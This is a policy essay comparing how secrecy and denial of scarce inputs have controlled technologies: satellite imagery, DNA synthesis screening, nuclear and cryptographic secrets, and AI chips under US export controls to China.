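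Governments seem to want to depend less on American suppliers. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images that the US government had paid for, and companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes what Gulf states have done since the war began. In August Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which operate imaging satellites. The United Arab Emirates' five radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night, entered full operation in June.

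The blackout cannot explain all of this. The Emirates launched its first radar satellite in August 2024, 18 months before the war, and a defence pact has many purposes besides access to satellite images. Kelevitch also doubts that the Gulf states have gained independence, and says they have only managed to "change creditors". A Finnish company helped to build the Emirati satellites, and Finland belongs to the EU, which has already delayed images at Washington's request. China launched all of Pakistan's recent satellites.

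A state that controls its own satellites decides when to take a picture and who sees it, and Washington can no longer prevent this with a request to an American company. Each such state is one more whose cooperation the United States would need the next time it wanted to restrict images.

The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, put more weight on adapting, saying in April that the military's war games should assume that an enemy is using commercial images to find American forces. Commanders had already moved most personnel at the threatened Gulf bases out of range of Iranian fire at the start of the war, which protects them regardless of who sells the images.

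## Gene synthesis: public sequences and a limited number of suppliers

A DNA molecule carries genetic instructions as a string of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. In gene synthesis, a customer sends a company the string as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it to them. Researchers use the service to develop vaccines, drugs and crops without first obtaining the organism a gene came from. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, put the world market at about $6 billion a year.

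Anyone who wanted to misuse gene synthesis would need a dangerous sequence, a supplier willing to make it and the laboratory skill to use the DNA. Biologists had published many of the sequences before anyone worried about synthesis, so governments have mostly tried to control the suppliers.

### Sequences in the open

Biologists routinely publish the genomes (complete genetic sequences) of disease-causing organisms because other laboratories need them to make tests, vaccines and treatments. Anyone can search these genomes in GenBank, a free database run by the US National Institutes of Health.

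David Baltimore and his student Vincent Racaniello sequenced poliovirus in 1981. In 2002 scientists in New York State made live poliovirus from the published sequence and commercially supplied DNA, with no virus to start from. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing" (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The sequence had already been public for two decades, and nobody could have withdrawn it.

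The 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, was a harder case because it existed only in preserved tissue, which made its sequence more useful to anyone who wanted the virus. American researchers had recovered its genes from victims' tissue and published them one after another. In October 2005 they published the last three of the eight gene segments in *Nature*, while a related team reported in *Science* that it had rebuilt the virus. Shortly before publication, officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on biological research that could be misused, to review the work. The board supported publication because it thought the benefits for vaccines and spotting dangerous new strains outweighed the risk.

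The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy protested in *The New York Times* that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus amounted to the design of a weapon. But withholding the last three segments would have kept only part of the genome secret, and other laboratories also had tissue from 1918.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, sent papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The teams had altered it so it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had already told a conference the result was "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

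*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. It asked the journals to print the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It thought the risk of misuse outweighed the likely benefit to vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds. The US health department agreed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research, though American physicists had withheld their own fission papers in 1940. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to enforce the request.

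The board wanted people with a legitimate need, such as health officials tracking the virus, to receive the missing details privately. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 and called for full publication instead. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which gave more detail about how easily the altered viruses spread. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

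The board had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that the board "couldn't make redaction work". No international system existed for passing the details to the right people, and no agency would set one up. Weapons laboratories have clearances and security officers for this purpose, but flu researchers worked in dozens of countries and had nothing similar. Berns's account shows that the plan was impractical in 2012, but it doesn't show that selective access to biological data can never work.

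American officials then focused on which experiments to fund. A March 2012 policy called for closer review of proposals involving 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The health department's 2013 rules for H5N1 went further and would fund certain experiments only if, among other conditions, the researchers expected to share the results widely, which ruled out experiments whose results the department thought too dangerous to share. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused such work for a year from January 2012, and in October 2014 the government stopped funding some of it while it wrote a broader policy. The government's rules covered only research it paid for.

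### From hiding sequences to screening orders

Order screening leaves the sequences public and controls the molecules, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to control uranium ore while the physics became widely known. The supplier's software compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert examines the order, and the company checks who the customer is and why they want the material. The company can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and tell the authorities.

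The companies started this themselves, partly to head off badly written laws. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make smallpox virus without permission, but worded the ban so broadly that it arguably covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers feared that filling an innocent order could make them party to a serious felony. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome, which was delivered to a house in London. He had followed scientists' advice to make it as harmless as possible, but the story embarrassed the industry. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, which relied on volunteers and eventually lapsed.

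Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009. Its members agreed to screen every order, check their customers and keep records for eight years. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

Screening costs money, mostly for the experts who examine doubtful matches, and the price of DNA has fallen much faster than their pay. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a fixed list. Critics thought it was weaker than the screening many companies already did, and the suppliers withdrew it within months. Companies are still tempted to save money on screening, because skipping it lets them deliver faster and charge less.

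The US health department issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics laboratory, found that most suppliers followed it. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office, went further by requiring researchers with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that declared that they screened. It was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.

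The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, American researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules applied. The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will test screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' own declarations. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 units or more, verify their customers and report flagged orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

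| Place | Instrument | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | In use |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

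The European proposal would allow fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They argue that the American approach can still influence suppliers abroad, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers that want American customers have a reason to screen, whatever their own governments require. China has no national screening policy, yet BGI and Tsingke, two of its large suppliers, belong to the consortium.

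The American policy does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* quotes an estimate that about a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States receives no federal money. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would require it of every supplier that sells in the United States. NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

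### How concentrated the suppliers are

Gene synthesis has a choke point if measured by volume, because a few large companies dominate the market and most of them screen orders. But Zakaria and colleagues report more than 700 known suppliers, only 69 of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, so 69 is a minimum. The number of suppliers matters more than their sales volume for stopping a determined buyer, who needs only one willing seller. Researchers in 15 African countries told interviewers that their suppliers did little or no screening.

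A test published in 2024 suggests that consortium membership does not guarantee effective screening either. Researchers at MIT ordered material related to the 1918 virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders, including 12 consortium members. The consortium said its members had screened correctly and called the test misleading, arguing that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with well-known MIT laboratories. But Zakaria and colleagues describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. On either account, the companies' judgement of the customer mattered as much as their software, and that judgement is harder for a regulator to test.

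Desktop synthesis machines weaken this form of control because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without placing an order. Each sale adds another holder of the technology. There are fewer manufacturers than laboratories, so regulators have tried to make manufacturers responsible for how their machines are used after sale. The 2024 framework called on them to build screening into the machines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The 2026 policy requires machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work.

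That rule covers new machines. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require it. Staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

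### What remains secret

Screening has created some narrower secrets. Suppliers need a list of sequences to look for, and although most entries come from public databases, a reader can learn from the selection which parts of a genome matter most. Department of Energy reviewers had a similar worry when they blacked out the Nth Country Experiment's list of public sources. The consortium keeps a shared database for its members. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, encrypts both the list and the customer's order and compares them in encrypted form. The supplier can check an order without being able to read the list, and the customer's commercial secrets stay private.

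Secrecy makes screening lists harder to improve. When the US government asked for comments on its guidance in 2020, suppliers complained that the lack of an official list led companies to screen inconsistently, and said a public database would cut their costs. Others later warned that publishing a list could help people who want to cause harm. The Common Mechanism, a screening program free to any supplier, has publicly available code. Under the 2026 policy, NIST will maintain the official list.

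Sentinel Bio's staff also want to hide which suppliers would let a dangerous order through. Suppose four in five suppliers screened and their checks caught nine dangerous orders in ten, which is close to Sentinel's goals for 2030. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught, but one who knew which companies did not screen would have almost none. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the US government will publish a list of approved suppliers because grant holders need to know where they may buy. Some unlisted companies may screen without seeking approval, so the list will not show exactly which companies fail to screen, but it will reduce the uncertainty that Sentinel wants to preserve.

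A study in *Science* in October 2025 revived the idea of selective access that had failed in 2012. Researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations showed that AI protein-design tools could defeat some screening software. They kept the problem confidential while software makers prepared a patch, as programmers do with security flaws. The patched software missed 3 per cent of the dangerous sequences in a second test, Epstein and colleagues report. The paper describes the findings, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation, controls access to the sensitive data and code. IBBIS checks who applicants are and what they plan to do, and applies stricter conditions to the more hazardous files.

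Unlike the H5N1 board, the journal and the research team thus had an organisation willing to decide who may see the details. The patch is good evidence that the temporary secrecy gave defenders useful time. There is much weaker evidence for the lasting restrictions, because outsiders cannot tell whether they have stopped any misuse, and other researchers with similar AI tools could repeat the work. The restrictions also hinder science, because under the IBBIS arrangement anyone who wants to check the result must first satisfy a committee. *Dual dual-use research of concern* sets out the usual principle that a paper must contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, though it lets editors change or refuse a paper whose likely harm exceeds its benefit.

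Some AI developers have also withheld public data from their own models. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained Evo 2, a model that can write DNA sequences, without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Tests after training found that the model handled human viruses poorly, as intended. Researchers have used the Evo family to design working viruses that infect only bacteria, so the developers had reason to be careful about viruses that infect other organisms. The exclusion also makes Evo 2 less useful to people developing vaccines. It limits what the model can do for someone with little expertise, but the missing genomes are still in GenBank, and a laboratory with enough skill and computing power could train its own model on them.

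## The four cases compared

If secrecy works best when few people have the inputs a technology needs, that pattern should appear in the four cases. The table has six rows because nuclear weapons and cryptography each involved two secrets, one kept much more successfully than the other.

| What was secret | Scarcest input | Holders at first | Holders later | How long it lasted | What ended it | Control that remained |
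|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design | Enriched uranium or plutonium | One state in 1945 | Fewer than a dozen states | Four years at most | Spying, later unaided design | Limits on material and plants |
| Gas centrifuge design | Precision engineering | Four allied governments and the Soviet Union in 1960 | At least 20 countries | About 15 years | Theft and independent invention | Export controls that slow weaker states |
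| Public-key cryptography | People working on the problem | One agency in 1970 | Anyone | 6 years 5 months | Independent discovery | Limits on exported products, until 2000 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | People working on the problem | IBM and the NSA in 1974 | Anyone | 14 to 16 years | Independent discovery | None |
| Pictures of the Gulf war, 2026 | Imaging satellites | Two states in 1962 | At least 25 states | Up to four months, for one company's customers | The company restored them | Requests to American and allied suppliers |
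| Methods in the H5N1 papers, 2011 | Suppliers willing to make the DNA | No early count | More than 700 suppliers | About six months | A decision to publish | Screening of DNA orders |

Some of these lifetimes are rough. Soviet spies had the bomb's design before the 1949 test, so four years is an upper limit. The centrifuge figure is the time from the 1960 agreement to Khan's theft, which Burr places barely 15 years later. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 14 years if the secrecy ended with den Boer's partial use of the idea in 1988, or 16 if it ended with Murphy's publication in 1990.

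### What concentration explains

Concentrated inputs did not make secrets last longer. The bomb's design and the centrifuge both started with few holders, but the design stayed secret for at most four years and the centrifuge for about 15. The two cryptographic secrets needed no rare equipment, and one lasted about six and a half years and the other 14 to 16.

The concentration of inputs is a much better guide to how much control remained once a secret was out. After 1949 the secret of the bomb's basic design was no longer safe, yet a state without enriched uranium or plutonium still could not build a bomb. Once public-key cryptography was published, nobody could stop people from using it.

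People often need an input to use an idea but not to discover it. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb without touching any plutonium, so the scarcity of plutonium did not protect the design. Satellite pictures are different because nobody can work out by reasoning what is parked on an airfield. An outsider needs a satellite, or a supplier who has one, so scarcity protected the secret itself while only two states had such satellites.

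That protection weakened with each new supplier. By 2020 at least a dozen companies in eight countries offered images far sharper than the 2-metre images of Israel that American firms could sell, according to Michigan Public (2023). Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reports that in August 2023 NOAA lifted the remaining American limits on resolution except over Israel.

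The centrifuge is the hardest case for the hypothesis, because it spread even though few governments had it in 1960. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012), which draws on Kemp's research, suggests why. The Manhattan Project gave all its centrifuge work to one laboratory, run by Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, and dropped the method in 1944 because his machines were unreliable. Zippe and a fellow prisoner, the German physicist Max Steenbeck, solved the problem in the Soviet Union by spinning the rotor on the tip of a needle, using loose bearings so that it could settle around its own centre of mass, and driving it with electromagnetic fields, as in an electric motor. None of this needed special materials, and most of the engineering dated from around 1900.

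There were few holders in 1960 mainly because few people had tried hard enough, and one well-funded programme had given up. A count of holders is misleading when outsiders can make the input themselves, and it goes out of date as ordinary manufacturing improves. Kemp cites once-secret American and British government studies that support his view that nearly any state can build a centrifuge.

Differential cryptanalysis is a problem for the hypothesis in the other direction, since it stayed secret longest of the four but needed no scarce equipment. One reason may be that few people knew about it. Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, including himself, and several consultants. Nobody has published how many people at the NSA knew. If 30 people knew, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it per year, there was a 62 per cent chance that none would leak it in 16 years.

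Skilled code-breakers were scarce, since the open field had only a few dozen researchers, and a defender of the hypothesis could argue that they were the scarce input. But this argument makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because anyone can look back at a secret that lasted and find something that was scarce. The hypothesis is useful only if people can name the scarce input and count its holders before they know how long the secret lasted.

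### Other explanations

Demand may matter more than supply. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and built no bomb, so the short list of nuclear states partly reflects what governments wanted. Demand for easier key-sharing might also explain why public-key cryptography became public sooner than differential cryptanalysis. The concentration of inputs cannot explain that difference, because both required the same inputs.

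Another possibility is that governments can control a technology when they can see others using it. Gaseous diffusion was easy to notice because it needed so much power. Wellerstein recalls that a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the inside of an electrical station near Sverdlovsk, and CIA analysts spent several months matching its switchboard to the plants they knew about. They found a large amount of electricity going somewhere else and so discovered a diffusion plant. Making plutonium releases krypton-85, a gas that other countries can detect in the air. Centrifuges have no such marker, and Burr reports a 1960 estimate that a small centrifuge plant would need only about four megawatts.

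Activity that others can see is easier to police but harder to keep secret. A code-breaking agency can read messages for years without the victim noticing, which may be why secrecy suits code-breaking better than it suits weapons that need testing.

Alliances also explain some results. The 1990 embargo on satellite images, the centrifuge agreement and the EU's 24-hour delay in 2026 all depended on friendly suppliers. A country can sometimes get suppliers to cooperate even if it has no licensing power over them. CJR reports that in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory. Iran, by contrast, could turn to China and Russia, which had no reason to do what Washington wanted.

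The result also depends on the adversary. No private group has made its own fissile material for a bomb, but several states have. DNA screening makes most sense against a person acting alone, since a state can make its own DNA. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the new American policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for skilled individuals to obtain dangerous DNA. Gronvall cautions that people can alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA, so even complete screening would leave other routes open.

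Nuclear material was scarce because producing it required huge plants, which were also visible and which only states could pay for. Concentration, visibility and the type of adversary are therefore all reasons to expect control of the bomb to last, and the case can't show which of them mattered most.

### What four cases cannot prove

These four technologies were hand-picked. People know about them because their secrets came out, so the comparison leaves out any secret that is still safe. Most of the evidence also comes from American agencies, which worked under the same laws and learned from one another. Four cases are too few to separate five explanations that tend to occur together.

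The comparison can still show how secrecy succeeds or fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work elsewhere. But the works she reviews draw different conclusions from the same history. Grace found that Szilard's secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success, while Ord concluded from the Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's.

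Three other technologies would test the results better:

- Stealth aircraft would test whether a design stays secret once a state uses it. Some of the underlying theory was public, since Lockheed's engineers drew on a paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev. If countries that recovered wreckage or stole files still took decades to build a comparable aircraft, skill in manufacturing must have mattered more than the design.
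- Chip lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon, would test denial without much secrecy. For years a single Dutch company, ASML, has been the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns, and governments have restricted its sales to China. Much of the science is public, and China badly wants the machines. If China is soon making its own in quantity, even a single supplier gives only a delay.
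- Jet engines would test practical know-how. Anyone who buys an airliner can take its engines apart, and textbooks explain how they work, yet only a few companies make the best ones. If that stays true after decades of copying, know-how can be a lasting barrier without a secret design.

A fairer test would choose its cases by a rule. A researcher could take every item on the Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List for one year in the early 1980s and compare who had each technology then with who had it 20 years later. The list would leave out technologies that officials had not thought worth controlling, but it would include forgotten failures and successes.

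### The 1982 criteria and the 1985 directive

The 1982 National Academies panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, faced a practical version of the same question. American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American university research to build weapons. The panel would have restricted that research only if the technology met four conditions: it was moving quickly into use, it had direct military applications or involved dual-use production techniques, it offered the Soviet Union a significant near-term advantage, and it had no source outside the United States and friendly countries with equally secure controls.

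The bomb's design in 1945 would have met all four of the panel's criteria. Differential cryptanalysis in 1974 probably would have too, although nobody in the West could rule out that Soviet code-breakers had already found it. The centrifuge would have failed in 1960, because the Soviet Union already had better machines than the United States. Yet stolen centrifuge designs later helped Pakistan build a bomb. The panel had considered only the Soviet Union as an adversary. It acknowledged that it had not examined the spread of technology to the Third World and recommended a separate study.

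Public-key cryptography shows that the last condition is harder to apply to ideas than to equipment and production techniques. Officials can count the firms that sell a machine, but when Ellis wrote his report in 1970, GCHQ had no way to know how close anyone outside was to the same idea.

The panel knew of no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a serious loss, and it was confident that equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade had done more damage. It did not conclude that the campuses were safe, because Soviet collection was growing and some university work was moving closer to products. It worried most about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that visitors could pick up by working in a laboratory. For the few cases that met all four conditions but did not merit classification, it therefore proposed letting the government bar nationals of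 certain countries from taking part in government-funded research, but not from classrooms.

For everything else the National Academies panel preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead through better research. Its main example was the transistor. The panel credited the free sharing of information in the early 1950s with giving the United States its lead in electronics and computers. This is plausible, but the panel had no secret transistor programme to compare it with. The strategy also offers little protection against old weapons that are still dangerous.

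In September 1985 the Reagan administration issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. These results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must decide whether to do so before it awards the money. Otherwise no one may restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

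The directive gave agencies a choice between classifying research and leaving it alone, without the panel's four conditions or intermediate controls. The exception for statutes is large because it leaves the Atomic Energy Act, secrecy orders and export law in place. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, welcomed the directive's opening but warned of a loophole in the text and the accompanying memorandum.

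Of the six secrets in the table, the directive applies only to the bird-flu research. Because that work was unclassified, the directive helps explain why the government asked for changes to the papers instead of ordering them. It would not have covered IBM's cipher team, Planet or GCHQ, because it does not apply to private companies' own research or to foreign governments.

### A working rule

The cases support a working rule that secrecy about ideas delays the spread of a technology, while lasting control comes from an input that its holders can deny to others. Each control also makes the other harder to get around. Pakistan had stolen centrifuge designs but still needed a smuggling network to get the equipment. But losing one control can weaken the other. The plutonium design that the Soviet Union stole let it make a bomb from poorer ore, which undermined the Western attempt to control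 the supply of the best uranium.

The rule has exceptions. An idea can stay secret for a long time even if using it takes no scarce equipment, as differential cryptanalysis did, but nobody can plan on this, because the people keeping the secret cannot know how many outsiders are looking for it or how close they are to finding it. Denial fails when outsiders learn to make the input themselves, as they did with the centrifuge, or when a supplier outside the alliance will sell it. Against someone with little skill, denial may work even when the knowledge is public, which is the premise of DNA screening. Secrecy can also interfere with denial. DNA suppliers complained that they could not screen consistently without an official public list, and leaks from the talks on centrifuge secrecy alerted the world that the machine was worth having.

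## Compute and model weights: the AI inputs that can be guarded

If lasting control comes from inputs that holders can deny to others, AI has two candidates. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes from chips that very few companies can make. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored in files that a company can keep on its own machines.

### From lithography machines to data centres

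The best AI chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes these machines. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses them to make processors that other companies have designed. It then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, names the suppliers at each step in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

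| Step | Main suppliers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 1 |
| Making the best processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 3 |
| Joining processors to memory | TSMC | 1 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 5 large ones |

ASML and TSMC could each stop an outsider by refusing to deal with it. The three memory makers would all have to refuse. But the United States and its allies control exports of memory as well as chipmaking machines, so in practice the three count as one holder.

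An outsider would struggle to obtain large amounts of compute even without export law. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion.

Governments can count and withhold chips because each chip is a physical object in one place. An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, so a hundred thousand of them need 100 megawatts and a great deal of cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite photographs to follow the construction of a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. It counted a building as running if the photographs showed vapour above its cooling towers, coloured blurs left by moving fans, or cars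 parked outside. By August 2026 it estimated that the site drew 170 megawatts and held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model that Epoch AI uses as its unit of compute.

Chips also go out of date. Epoch AI found that, for Nvidia designs since the V100, the last leading model trained on a chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip's release. A country that relies on smuggled chips must therefore keep smuggling new ones, whereas the Soviet Union had to steal the plutonium design only once.

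### Export controls and the gap with China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, which Nvidia sold in China, and loosened them later that year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened them further. Officials now review applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. A seller may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it has sold in the United States. An American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, and the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

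Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not explain why, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to make China less dependent on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so that stock has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make in 2026. The Chinese government, not American law, kept those chips out of China, apparently because it would rather have less compute now than rely on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

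Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which would put Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's main bottleneck is memory, and its leading 2025 chip contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Its Chinese manufacturer also lacks ASML's best machines, which will probably keep its circuits about half as dense as TSMC's until 2030. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, it would produce about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

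These figures compare the chips' rated arithmetic speed, which overstates Huawei's weakness for some uses. How fast a chip runs a model often depends more on how fast it can read its memory, and on that measure Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's per dollar. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, where Nvidia links 72. But Nvidia's software is better and gets more performance out of each chip.

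The Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia makes the equivalent of all Horinger's chips in about a day and a half. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

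Smuggling is the largest known failure of the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give the estimate some support, since in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

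Unlike enriched uranium, chips can be used remotely, so a Chinese company can also rent chips that stay abroad. It can train a model on them and copy the weights home, and revoking its access afterwards does not get the weights back. In June 2026 the bureau confirmed that a company with its headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). On 16 November it issued a further rule to stop customers from evading the restrictions through data centres in third countries, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports. Data centres must now check who owns their customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that sellers need new licences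 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

### Why the protection fades

Export controls limit how much compute a rival has, but a given AI capability takes less compute every year. A developer pays to train a model once, then pays to run it each time someone uses it, and the two costs fall at different rates.

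The better-known figure is for the cost of running models. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. Rates vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year, on a mathematics competition, to a thousandfold.

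Training costs fall more slowly. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts the gain from better algorithms at about 3.2-fold a year. Chips also improve, and the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows 1.3-fold a year. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability about fourfold a year. The table starts from a model that cost $1 billion to train and a job that costs $1,000 to run.

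| Years later | Cost of training | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1,000 |
| 1 | $250 million | $77 |
| 2 | $63 million | $5.92 |
| 3 | $16 million | $0.46 |

Many companies and some universities can afford $16 million. If training costs fell only threefold a year, the figure after three years would be $37 million, which does not change the conclusion much.

Better algorithms also help a country that cannot buy newer chips. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 H200s today. With algorithms improving 3.2-fold a year, the same result would need about 10,000 after two years. The Express Tribune reports that several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. On these assumptions, the chip shortage would delay such a company by about two years, provided it learned the better methods.

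People who use AI models without training them need only enough compute to run them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that in 2025 the best openly available models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Limits on compute can't keep such models from someone who already has a gaming computer.

How much it matters that controls weaken over time depends on the danger, as it did with old weapons. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have used a better one to fix those flaws. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would stay dangerous however far the leading developers had moved on, unless governments had used the delay to build defences.

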